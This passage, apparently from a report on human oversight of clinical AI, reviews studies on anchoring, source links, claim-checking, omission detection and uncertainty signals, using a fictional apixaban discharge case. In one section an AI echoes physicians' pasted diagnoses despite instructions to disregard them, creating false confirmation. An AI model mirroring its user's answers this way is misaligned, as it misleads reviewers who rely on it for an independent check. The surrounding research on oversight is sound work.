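The first answer a person sees tends to influence their later judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who sees the software's "abnormal" result before listening to a patient's heart may listen for a murmur and interpret an ambiguous sound as one. Judging first is meant to prevent this. The doctor examines the evidence and records an answer before seeing the software's. If the two differ, the doctor knows at least one is wrong and can look again.

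*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this technique with an AI system that gradually failed. The 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

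The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI's recommendations were 90% correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could replay the recording before answering again. The researchers used their initial answers to measure how well people did without AI.

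Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 90%. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. They rejected some of the bad recommendations, but too few to offset the harm from the rest.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Every AI recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so those who judged first ended up with the AI's wrong answer almost half the time.

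The experiment provides better evidence that judging first failed to protect the participants than that it made them do worse. The difference between the groups changed significantly across the blocks (p = 0.037), but individual scores varied widely. The 12.5-point gap in the last block is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three from each group, reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline.

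#### Why doctors might give up a correct answer

Among participants who judged first, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed about the same throughout the experiment, but confidence in their initial answers fell. This confidence was significantly lower by the third block, while trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants questioned their own judgement when they should have questioned the AI.

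A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly without help and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

doctor right, AI wrong: 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03

doctor wrong, AI right: 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24

On these figures, the AI is right in eight out of nine disagreements, so the doctor has good reason to defer to it. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, only the doctor is right in 37.5% of cases and only the AI is right in 12.5%. The doctor is then right in three out of four disagreements, but will still defer if they believe the AI is 96% accurate.

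The number of disagreements also rises, in this example from 27% of cases to 50%. This could alert the doctor that the AI is failing. But a doctor who trusts the AI may take the disagreements as their own mistakes, lose confidence and defer to it even more. Judging first could reinforce this by showing the doctor every disagreement. The published procedure didn't include feedback on whether participants' answers were correct, so they had no direct way to find out whether they or the AI were making the mistakes.

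Schlicker and colleagues describe this explanation as exploratory. They didn't manipulate confidence or trust separately, so they can't tell whether falling confidence caused people to defer or accompanied it.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study also judged first, but they abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show whether judging first helped physicians keep any of their other correct answers.

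#### What the heart-sound experiment leaves open

Participants had only a recording, a picture of it and a few details about the patient. A doctor in a clinic could also check vital signs, examine the patient or order a scan, and might have more reason to trust a judgement supported by other evidence. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, but the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for experience and self-rated skill in listening to hearts.

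The blocks always came in the same order, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the failing AI from that of fatigue or practice. Fatigue is unlikely to explain most of the decline, because the accuracy of the initial answers stayed stable. The last block combined completely wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, and the researchers cannot tell which mattered more.

Real systems may fail less abruptly, perhaps for only one group of patients, and busy doctors may find such failures even harder to notice. A short experiment also cannot measure effects over months or years. Schlicker and colleagues suggest judging first might help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, which would be a reason to use it even if it didn't improve their immediate decisions.

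#### When the AI is usually right

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before making their own judgement with physicians who saw it afterwards, using an AI that performed well. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases based on real patients and asked for possible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and next steps. Some physicians saw the analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 before they answered. The others answered first with conventional resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers and decided whether to change them. The software could also show where its analysis matched or differed from the physician's and criticise each proposed diagnosis.

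Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output first, 82% when they judged first, and 75% when they used only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first.

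These results don't show that seeing the AI first is safer. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and GPT-4 averaged 87% on its own against the physicians' 75%, so a physician who relied more heavily on the AI would usually score better. Even under these favourable conditions, scores for diagnoses and next steps fell in 8% of the judge-first cases after physicians consulted the AI, and rose in 36%. Schlicker and colleagues tested the opposite situation in their last block, where relying on the AI was always a mistake.

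The 75% baseline came from the initial answers of the physicians who judged first. No separate group reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

The trial also revealed a practical problem with judging first. When physicians pasted in their own answers, the AI tended to repeat them, even though it had been told to disregard them. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 judge-first cases, compared with 3% of a matched sample where the AI went first. A doctor could mistake this repetition for independent confirmation. To prevent this, the software would have to complete its own analysis before it received the doctor's.

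It would also have to make sure that doctors actually judged first. Six of the 43 physicians in the judge-first group did not follow the instructions in every case, although a facilitator was available throughout. Some pasted in the case without their answers. In an analysis that excluded these six, judging first took 92 seconds longer per case, which is a considerable amount of time in a busy clinic.

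### Choosing a remedy for the task

There is reasonable evidence that AI can improve doctors' average performance in open-ended diagnosis. Bokov and colleagues cite two 2026 meta-analyses, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which clinicians who used language models outperformed those working alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, study design and type of case, and the evidence carried substantial risks of bias, including a tendency for journals to publish favourable results.

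In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before seeing suggestions from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the suggestions, average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3% for senior doctors and from 42.2% to 68.8% for less senior ones. Doctors who judge first can therefore still improve a lot when the AI's suggestions are good. The study did not compare this order with seeing the AI's suggestions first, so the order may have contributed nothing to the gains.

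Average accuracy can rise while doctors remain poor at rejecting bad advice. For example, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. The review also includes the evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. Patients can benefit overall if the AI is right often enough, but errors that their doctors accept will still harm some of them.

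Hospitals have some reason to give difficult imaging cases to experienced radiologists, who resisted wrong suggestions better than others did, but little reason to expect heat maps to help reviewers catch errors. For diagnosis from written cases, step-by-step reasoning is a better choice than a ranked list, although its advantage may come mainly from more accurate answers. Training is still worthwhile for people who need to understand the software, but the evidence here doesn't reliably show how many errors it prevents.

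Judging first has the weakest support as protection against a failing system, and the best test of it covered only one narrow task. It may work better when the doctor can check a disagreement against other evidence. A hospital that tries it should hide the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded a judgement, and tell doctors how the system has performed recently instead of quoting an old validation score.

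These experiments tested diagnoses and classifications, so their results may not apply to drafted notes or discharge summaries. If doctors had to write their own summary before reading the AI's draft, they would lose most of the benefit of having one. A doctor could instead make only a few important decisions first. In the apixaban case, before opening the draft, the doctor could read the hospital record and list the medicines the patient should take at home. That would probably reveal the stopped drug and the specialists' disagreement. This approach is untested, and it works only if the doctor has the time and access to read the record.

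## How should an output show the evidence behind it?

A doctor who has no time to read a whole hospital record before signing a summary needs the relevant parts of it beside the draft. Source links can provide them by connecting a statement in an AI output to the exact passage, test result or recording it is based on. Unlike an explanation of a model's prediction, a source link leads to evidence that exists independently of the AI. Much of the research on source links measures whether clinicians like and trust them, which does not show whether the links help clinicians catch more errors.

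### How software makes a source link

The software first divides the draft into pieces small enough to check. A sentence such as "She had a bleed on day 3 and is taking apixaban" makes two claims, and the record may support only one. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes FActScore, a method that breaks a long text into "atomic facts" and measures the share that a knowledge source supports. Some tools instead link whole sentences to evidence, which is simpler, but evidence for one claim can make the whole sentence look supported.

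Next, the software searches the sources for passages that might support each claim. One method ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, used this method on reports of clinical trials. They cut each report into chunks of 1,400 characters that overlapped by 200, so that the software would be less likely to miss a statement that ran across a boundary. Another method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then calculates how closely two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

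similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the directions are identical, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

The tool in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) links chart summaries to clinical notes. It records which note each summary sentence came from, uses embeddings to compare that sentence with every sentence in the note, and links it to the one with the highest similarity score. When a clinician clicks on the summary sentence, the note opens alongside, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. The software classifies a score of 0.70 or more as "verified" and anything lower as "unverified". The developers chose 0.70 after clinicians on their team reviewed the quality of the matches, but did not formally validate it.

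"Verified" is a misleading name for this category because a sentence can be similar to a passage without being supported by it. "Continue apixaban" and "do not continue apixaban" name the same drug and share most of their words. Liang and colleagues compared AI-written explanations with the passages their search had found, and the median similarity was 0.49 for supported statements and 0.46 for the rest. They concluded that similarity could not be used to distinguish the two. Their embedding model and passage lengths differed from those in the chart tool, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.70 threshold. But the small difference is a good reason to label such a sentence "matched" until its meaning has been checked.

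Finally, the software displays the passage to the reviewer. The wording alone is often not enough, because many statements in a clinical record were true when written but may no longer be. The display should also include the entry's date, author and status, such as whether a drug order is active or stopped, or whether a test result is preliminary or final.

### Three checks on a cited statement

Ashoo divides verifying an AI answer into three checks. In the source check, the reviewer confirms that the source exists and contains the information. In the interpretation check, the reviewer decides whether the AI has read the source correctly, including its limits and exceptions. In the conclusion check, the reviewer decides whether the answer follows from all the evidence and suits this patient.

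Chatbots that cite medical literature often fail the source check. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers examined the references in 88 answers and found fabricated or misrepresented ones in 29 (33%). Half of those 88 answers were wrong, a much larger share than in the whole exam. Adjusting for this gives a rate of about 23%:

0.783 × 15.9% + 0.217 × 50% ≈ 23%

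The 15.9% is the rate among correct answers, so even a correct answer can come with a bad reference. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of nonexistent references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

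Software that can link only to documents in the patient's record largely avoids invented sources. The reviewer must still confirm that the linked document supports the claim. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* points out that even an authoritative source may not support the statement it is cited for.

Reviewers can miss small interpretation errors if they only glance at the source. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) includes an answer that gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Another answer turned a Class IIa recommendation into a stronger Class I recommendation. A reviewer could find either error only by comparing the exact number or grade with the source passage.

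A case in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the conclusion check matters. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma has a racing heartbeat. An AI model correctly identifies adenosine as the standard first treatment and recommends it. But adenosine can severely narrow the airways in people with asthma, and the reference answer is verapamil instead. The model could link to an accurate source for the standard recommendation and still recommend the wrong treatment for her.

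In the fictional discharge case, "continue apixaban" passes the source check because the admission medication list includes the drug. The instruction fails the interpretation check because the list records what the patient was taking when she arrived, while "continue" implies that she is taking the drug now. The list can't settle the conclusion check, for which the doctor needs to know about the bleed and the specialists' conflicting advice.

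If the display showed the list's date, the doctor could see that the list was several days old. If the display took the drug's current status from the hospital's orders, the doctor would see that the ward team had stopped the drug on day 3.

Parambath and colleagues' tool shows only one sentence from one note for each statement. Participants in their study found this intuitive and sufficient. But for apixaban, a single passage would leave out either the order that stopped the drug or the notes about restarting it. Statements about current treatment need to be shown with at least the latest relevant entry as well as the one the AI used.

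The three checks also take very different amounts of work. Ashoo calls the source check straightforward but doubts that doctors have time for the conclusion check. He argues that the AI saves doctors little of the original thinking if they have to reconstruct the whole argument to check its answer. Links mainly speed up the source check. They help less with the conclusion check, because the evidence that matters may be in a document the AI did not cite.

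### Information the draft leaves out

A reviewer can catch a fabricated statement by following its link and finding that the record does not support it, but an omitted fact has no link to follow. A doctor could open every link in the fictional discharge summary without reaching the record of the bleed. This gap is serious because major omissions far outnumbered major fabrications in Asgari and colleagues' study.

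Software can address this by also searching in the other direction. It would start with entries in the chart, compare each with the draft, and list the relevant ones that no statement in the draft reflects. For the fictional patient, the list could contain four entries:

- Day 3: bleed
- Day 3: apixaban stopped
- Day 5: cardiologist advises restarting apixaban at discharge
- Day 5: gastroenterologist advises waiting until day 12

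A doctor who read this list beside "continue apixaban" would see the disagreement and have an immediate reason not to sign, even though the list doesn't resolve it.

It is hard to decide which entries are relevant. A hospital stay produces many entries, and a good summary omits most of them. If the software listed every omitted entry, doctors would soon stop reading the list. If the model that wrote the draft also chose which entries to list, it could miss the bleed in both for the same reason. Fixed rules could reduce this risk for some types of information. For example, the software could always list any drug that staff started, stopped or changed during the stay if the draft omits it or describes it differently.

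Some systems discard part of the record before they write anything. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a summarising system that ranks the sentences in the source and keeps a fixed share of them. If the share is one-half and the record has 400 sentences, the drafting model sees 200. If a sentence about a bleed is discarded, the draft can't include that information unless it also appears in a sentence that was kept. The discarded sentences would be a natural place to look for omissions.

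The system ranks sentences by their average attention weight, which reflects how much one word influences the model's processing of another. In a standard model, the weights for each word add up to one, so the paper's formula would give every sentence the same score. The software presumably calculates something slightly different. A hospital would need to know what it calculates, because the ranking determines which facts can reach the summary.

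### Evidence in images

A statement about a scan needs a link to something the reviewer can see. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) contrasts different kinds of software for heart ultrasound. Some programs outline a heart chamber and calculate measurements from the outline, and a cardiologist can compare that outline with the image. Others predict a condition, such as severe narrowing of the aortic valve, directly from the video, without contours or blood-flow tracings. The cardiologist then cannot visually check how the software reached its answer, even if the software is usually right.

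Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, propose a system that would preserve the evidence behind each important statement in a radiology report. A sentence about a 7 mm lung nodule, for instance, could link to the measurement, the relevant image, the outlined region and the same nodule on earlier scans. Separate software would check for unsupported claims, confusion between left and right, and contradictions between the detailed findings and the overall impression. The radiologist would then edit and sign the report.

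This is a design with no clinical results. Both its authors work at Xylemed in Dubai, and they state that they have not validated its diagnostic performance. They also recognise that normal findings are hard to link to a place in the scan, because software can mark where a nodule is, but "no nodules" refers to the whole lung. For such statements, they would rely on report templates, consistency checks and the radiologist's own review. Templates carry a risk, because a pre-filled "normal" looks the same whether or not the radiologist examined that part of the scan.

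### Trust, accuracy and time

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a randomised evaluation of UroBot, a chatbot for urologists that searches for sources, cites them in its answers and displays their text. Thirty urologists compared it with ChatGPT on ten cases of urological cancer.

| Measure | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
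| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiable sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also trusted UroBot more, with good reason given these figures. But the experiment can't show how much the visible sources contributed, because UroBot differed from ChatGPT in how it found information as well as in how it displayed it. Better searching could explain the more accurate recommendations, and the display could have increased trust even without any gain in accuracy. The urologists also assessed correctness themselves, so convincing citations may have influenced those scores.

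About a quarter of UroBot's recommendations did not count as correct. Reviewers need to recognise these, but ratings of trust and verifiability don't show whether the source text helped urologists do so. A test would need to give different groups the same recommendations, including wrong ones, and show the source text to only some of the groups.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even when the citations were random. The study compared answers with no citations, one or five. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking did not necessarily lower their trust, because people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The questions were not clinical, but the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues found something similar among physicians, who usually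 gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the AI's wrong one.

Other information can also reassure physicians without helping them assess the model. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw predictions about treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, together with information about the model's quality. They rated the model as more reliable after reading this information, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about.

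Access to evidence can also lower trust when the evidence is poor. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics became more confident in their diagnoses when they could open the evidence behind an AI's output. Their trust fell sharply when they found fabricated or illogical evidence. A source link should lower trust in such cases, but it can do so only if the clinician opens the evidence and recognises the problem.

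Links could still be worthwhile if they saved time, even without improving detection. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a page for reviewing AI-written reports on how well patients with long-term conditions are following their treatment. The page places charts of patients' readings beside the sentences they support. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and compared the process with writing reports themselves, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 meant no difference.

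The physicians rated the ease of finding information at 5.08. The gain of 0.08 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.13, so the study provides hardly any evidence that the charts made information easier to find. They rated the time saved at 4.79, slightly worse than usual but not significantly so. The researchers did not time the reviews, so these ratings were impressions. The three physicians also disagreed about the time saved, with average ratings of 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38.

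Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians changed only about 8% of the content and found no safety-critical errors, but they felt they had to check all of it because they remained responsible for every report. This plausibly explains why accurate drafts may not save time, but the ratings don't establish it, because charts that did little to speed up checking could have produced the same result.

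Parambath and colleagues' one-click links received better ratings. Forty-six clinicians tried them on invented patient charts and gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Several said it spared them from scrolling through long notes to find a statement's source. They also preferred to check only some statements, usually important or unexpected ones. This saves time, but they could miss an error that looks routine, such as "continue apixaban". The researchers did not measure checking time or error detection, and all three have a financial interest in the company that developed the tool.

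### Visible reasoning and tool use

Some AI systems search guidelines, use clinical calculators or analyse images while working on an answer, and let the user see each step. Developers call such systems agentic. A record of these steps gives a reviewer more to inspect than a list of citations does, but it also takes longer to read.

Yan and colleagues had three physicians assess answers to 315 cases, drawn mainly from medical exams and textbooks. OpenAI's o3 model answered each case once with tools and once without, and GPT-4o, an older model, answered without showing any reasoning. The physicians ranked the three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, without knowing which model had produced which. They also compared the reasoning behind the two o3 answers and preferred the version with tools in 84% of cases, most often because the model had searched for and cited literature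 or guidelines.

The tools did much less to help physicians reject wrong answers. Yan and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first. Physicians did this with 49 of the wrong answers from o3 with tools (23.9%) and 67 of those from o3 without tools (27.4%), a difference of 3.5 percentage points that could be due to chance. They report a significant overall improvement, but their test combined over-reliance with the opposite mistake, ranking a correct answer below first place. Physicians made that mistake with 4.6% of the correct answers from o3 with tools and 52.9% of those from o3 without tools.

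These figures don't measure how often physicians would act on a wrong answer, because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, even if all three were wrong. An answer that came second may also have been acceptable. Still, the results show that visible evidence did not reliably separate good answers from bad ones. Of the 154 answers from o3 with tools that physicians ranked first, 49 (32%) were wrong. Across all cases, o3 with tools was right in only 34.9%, as scored by another AI model. Newer models may be more accurate, but their remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to spot.

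In 50 cases, physicians did not prefer the model's reasoning with tools. The main problem in 21 of these was circular or excessive reasoning, which physicians found time-consuming to read. In 15, the model had found relevant evidence but applied it wrongly. A reviewer needs to see the evidence that supports the recommendation and any important evidence against it, but rarely needs to see every search the software ran.

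### Automatic checks before human review

Software can also check each claim before a clinician sees the draft. A second AI model, or the same one with different instructions, checks whether the retrieved passages support the claim. The system can then correct an unsupported claim, remove it or flag it for the clinician.

Liang and colleagues used this approach to test how well AI judgements match their sources. They asked GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 to assess the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials, the risk that flaws in how researchers ran or reported a trial distorted its results. For each judgement, the software retrieved five passages from the trial report. GPT-5 then classified the judgement as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and quoted the text behind its decision.

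An AI can give the right answer without a source that shows why it is right. The retrieved passages supported only 60% to 65% of the judgements. GPT-5 reached the same broad conclusion as human reviewers about every trial's overall risk, but the passages supported only about 63% of those conclusions.

Ashoo cites the 60–65% figure as a sign of how much validation AI conclusions need. It doesn't mean that the other 35–40% were false, or that a similar share of statements in a discharge summary would lack support, because the models were assessing published trials, not patients. Some of the supporting text may have been elsewhere in the report, since the support rate rose as the software retrieved more passages. Some judgements were also about information missing from a report, which is hard to prove by quoting a passage. The choice of checker also mattered, as GPT-3.5 left many more judgements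 unresolved than GPT-5 did.

*MedProbeBench* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's checks of claims in AI-written clinical guidelines with the judgments of three senior medical experts, who independently assessed 200 of the claims against their cited references. GPT-4.1's precision was 87.3% and its recall 85.6%. If these figures treat "supported" as the positive result, about one in eight claims that GPT-4.1 accepted lacked support, and it rejected about one in seven that the experts accepted.

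The cardiology guideline study found a lower error rate. Experts examined 100 claims that its checker had accepted and found that five were wrong. After adjusting for how they had selected the claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The five errors were small departures from the source, such as a wrong heart-rate threshold, and none was a complete fabrication.

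A second AI checker also reviewed the claims. When it disputed a claim that the first had accepted, the claim was wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for claims chosen at random. These rates are based on only five errors, but they suggest that disagreement between checkers could help direct a clinician's attention.

Patient records are likely to be harder to check than guidelines. Piya and Beheshti note that records contain copied sections, template text and fragmented timelines. If a ward doctor copied an outdated instruction to "continue apixaban" from an old note into a new one, the checker could find recent text that appeared to support it.

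AgenticSum drafts a summary, then checks and corrects it. To estimate how much each sentence depended on the source, it scores each word by the share of the model's attention that went to the source rather than to the summary so far. It averages these scores over the sentence, then runs a separate check to test whether the source supports the sentence's meaning. It revises weak sentences and repeats the process until another component classifies the summary as ready.

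Piya and Beheshti report that AgenticSum outperformed single-step summarising in tests with hospital discharge records and visit notes. But the attention score could not show that a source was outdated. If a model took "continue apixaban" from the admission list, the sentence could score highly because the model's attention was concentrated on that list. The test of meaning would catch the error only if it also included the later order to stop the drug.

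A "verified" mark can therefore discourage a clinician from checking a statement that the software is poorly equipped to judge. In the earlier example of 50 errors, clinicians who found 30% of them missed 35. Suppose 40 of the 50 are ordinary errors and the other ten are statements based on real but outdated sources. An automatic checker flags 80% of the ordinary errors and none of the outdated statements. If clinicians correct everything it flags and don't check anything it marks as verified, they miss eight ordinary errors and all ten outdated statements. The total of 18 is far lower than 35, but clinicians working alone would have caught about three of the outdated statements.

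A more cautious display would flag problems without certifying the remaining statements. It could report what the software had done, such as "found in admission medication list", with the date. For medicines, the checker should also compare the draft with every later order. It could then flag "continue apixaban" because staff had stopped the drug on day 3, even though the sentence exactly matches the admission list.

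## How should uncertainty and conflicting evidence appear at the approval decision?

A flag beside "continue apixaban" tells the doctor that something is wrong with the line, but the right response depends on what is wrong. A doctor can check a misread note in a minute, while a disagreement between two specialists may need a phone call. At the approval decision, a reviewer may need to know that the model is unsure, that the record is incomplete, that the sources conflict, or that the case lies outside what anyone has tested the system on. Variants of the fictional discharge case show how these differ:

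| Problem | Example | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure | Repeated drafts give different instructions for apixaban | Check the instruction against the record |
| The record is incomplete | The gastroenterologist's note is not yet in the record | Find the missing advice before deciding |
| The sources conflict | Two specialists recommend different restart dates | Choose between them or ask them |
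| The case is outside the tested range | Developers tested the software only on short, simple admissions | Rely on the record instead of the draft |

A single confidence score would hide these differences. The model could assign high confidence to "continue apixaban" because the admission list includes the drug, even though the specialists disagree about when to restart it.

### Estimating how sure the model is

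Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that about 80% of outputs given 80% confidence are correct. Developers check this by grouping past outputs by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were correct.

Confidence scores help a reviewer find errors only if they tend to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, software that gives every draft 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which 50 to check. Researchers often measure how well scores separate right outputs from wrong ones with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

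Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, compared several such scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.585, compared with 0.677 for agreement across repeated answers. The idea behind measuring agreement is that a model without a firm basis for an answer tends to give different answers when asked again.

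Agreement among AI answers is a poor sign of correctness when the same misconception produces all of them. The system in this study generates eight answers to each question. If they differ, it searches the medical literature and tries again, for up to eight rounds. All eight answers agreed in the first round for 59% of the MedQA questions, but 100 of these 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, the answers agreed in the first round for 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement at the end of the process predicted correctness barely better than chance (AUROC 0.512), because the system stops as soon as all the answers match.

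Wang and colleagues therefore built ProbeGuard, which decides when the system should abstain from answering. When all eight answers agree, it first compares the reasons behind them, since sound answers should have reasons that support one another. It then has the model write search queries for evidence against the shared answer, retrieves the results, and generates eight new answers using that evidence.

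The majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers, depending on the question set, and for 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The difference is useful, but most of the wrong answers did not change after the challenge. Right answers are also much more common. In one MedQA test, the rates were 12.0% and 3.6%, or 12 wrong answers and about 23 right ones. If a clinician were alerted to every change, about two in three alerts would concern an answer that had been right.

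ProbeGuard combines the two checks into one score. It uses calibration questions, whose answers are known, to set a cut-off meant to keep the error rate among the questions it answers below a chosen limit. With a 15% limit, it answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Answering every unanimous question would have produced 13.4% errors, so the limit was not demanding. With more calibration questions, ProbeGuard could also meet a 10% limit, but it then answered only 22% of the unanimous questions.

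These tests used multiple-choice questions and small models, and no clinicians took part. A discharge summary has no fixed set of options to vote on, so the method may not work there. For now, a hospital can treat disagreement between repeated answers as a reason to check a statement, but it should not present agreement as a sign that the statement is right.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians benefit from seeing how uncertain an output is. The traffic-light ratings described earlier improved physicians' diagnostic scores. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and lists confidence signals as one factor. But three of the 11 reported over-reliance or related biases. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that when wrong AI advice misled examiners, the AI's own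 assessments were often unstable. A warning about this instability might have helped, but the researchers did not test one.

### Gaps, conflicts and unfamiliar cases

Software can find some gaps by comparing the record with a list of expected items. For example, the consistency checker in Kazemzadeh and Naderi's proposed radiology system would look for missing required fields. For a patient on a blood thinner, a hospital could require the record to include the drug's current status, the reason for any pause and a restart date. Such a check finds only gaps that somebody anticipated, so it would not reveal that another hospital had sent a letter that never reached the record.

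AI models that check notes can also overlook missing information, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls "omission blindness". One set of instructions in the paper tells the checking model to go through each item in the note whose wording differs from the transcript. If the note leaves out a fact, the model has no wording to compare.

Software can look for conflicts by pairing statements from the record and having a model classify each pair as consistent, contradictory or unrelated, but the number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that flags likely errors in medical summaries, used hospital discharge records that averaged about 358 sentences, or nearly 64,000 possible pairs per record. If the checker wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of them, it would raise about 640 false alarms. To reduce the number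 of pairs, the software would first have to group statements about the same drug or diagnosis.

A checker would also have to account for time. "Taking apixaban" on admission and "apixaban stopped" on day 3 are both true, and the later entry replaces the earlier one. The specialists' notes, "restart at discharge" and "wait until day 12", conflict only because the patient is due to go home before day 12. A checker would need the planned discharge date to determine whether they conflict.

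To identify unfamiliar cases, the software can compare the patient and the record with those in its validation tests, by age, language, specialty or length of stay. This works only if developers choose features that affect performance. Record length did in a study by Bedi and colleagues, who set their software to leave a fabrication unflagged in no more than 15% of documents. When they calibrated it on short discharge records and tested it on long ones, it left a fabrication unflagged in 17.5%. Checking for low confidence scores cannot replace this comparison, because a model can give a confident answer about a kind of patient it has never been tested on.

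### When the software withholds its advice

In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Selective prediction is meant to fix this by hiding advice that is likely to be wrong and leaving the decision to the clinician. Researchers usually evaluate it in simulations, which assume the clinician then decides as if there were no AI.

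*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each case, the clinician decided whether to give each of three standard treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of these conditions, or none.

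All the clinicians treated the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The remaining 134 saw some of the scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the 135 scores to withhold. Those 28 scores were right only about 10% of the time. The results below cover only the decisions they applied to.

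| Treatment decisions | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patient treated unnecessarily (false positive) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
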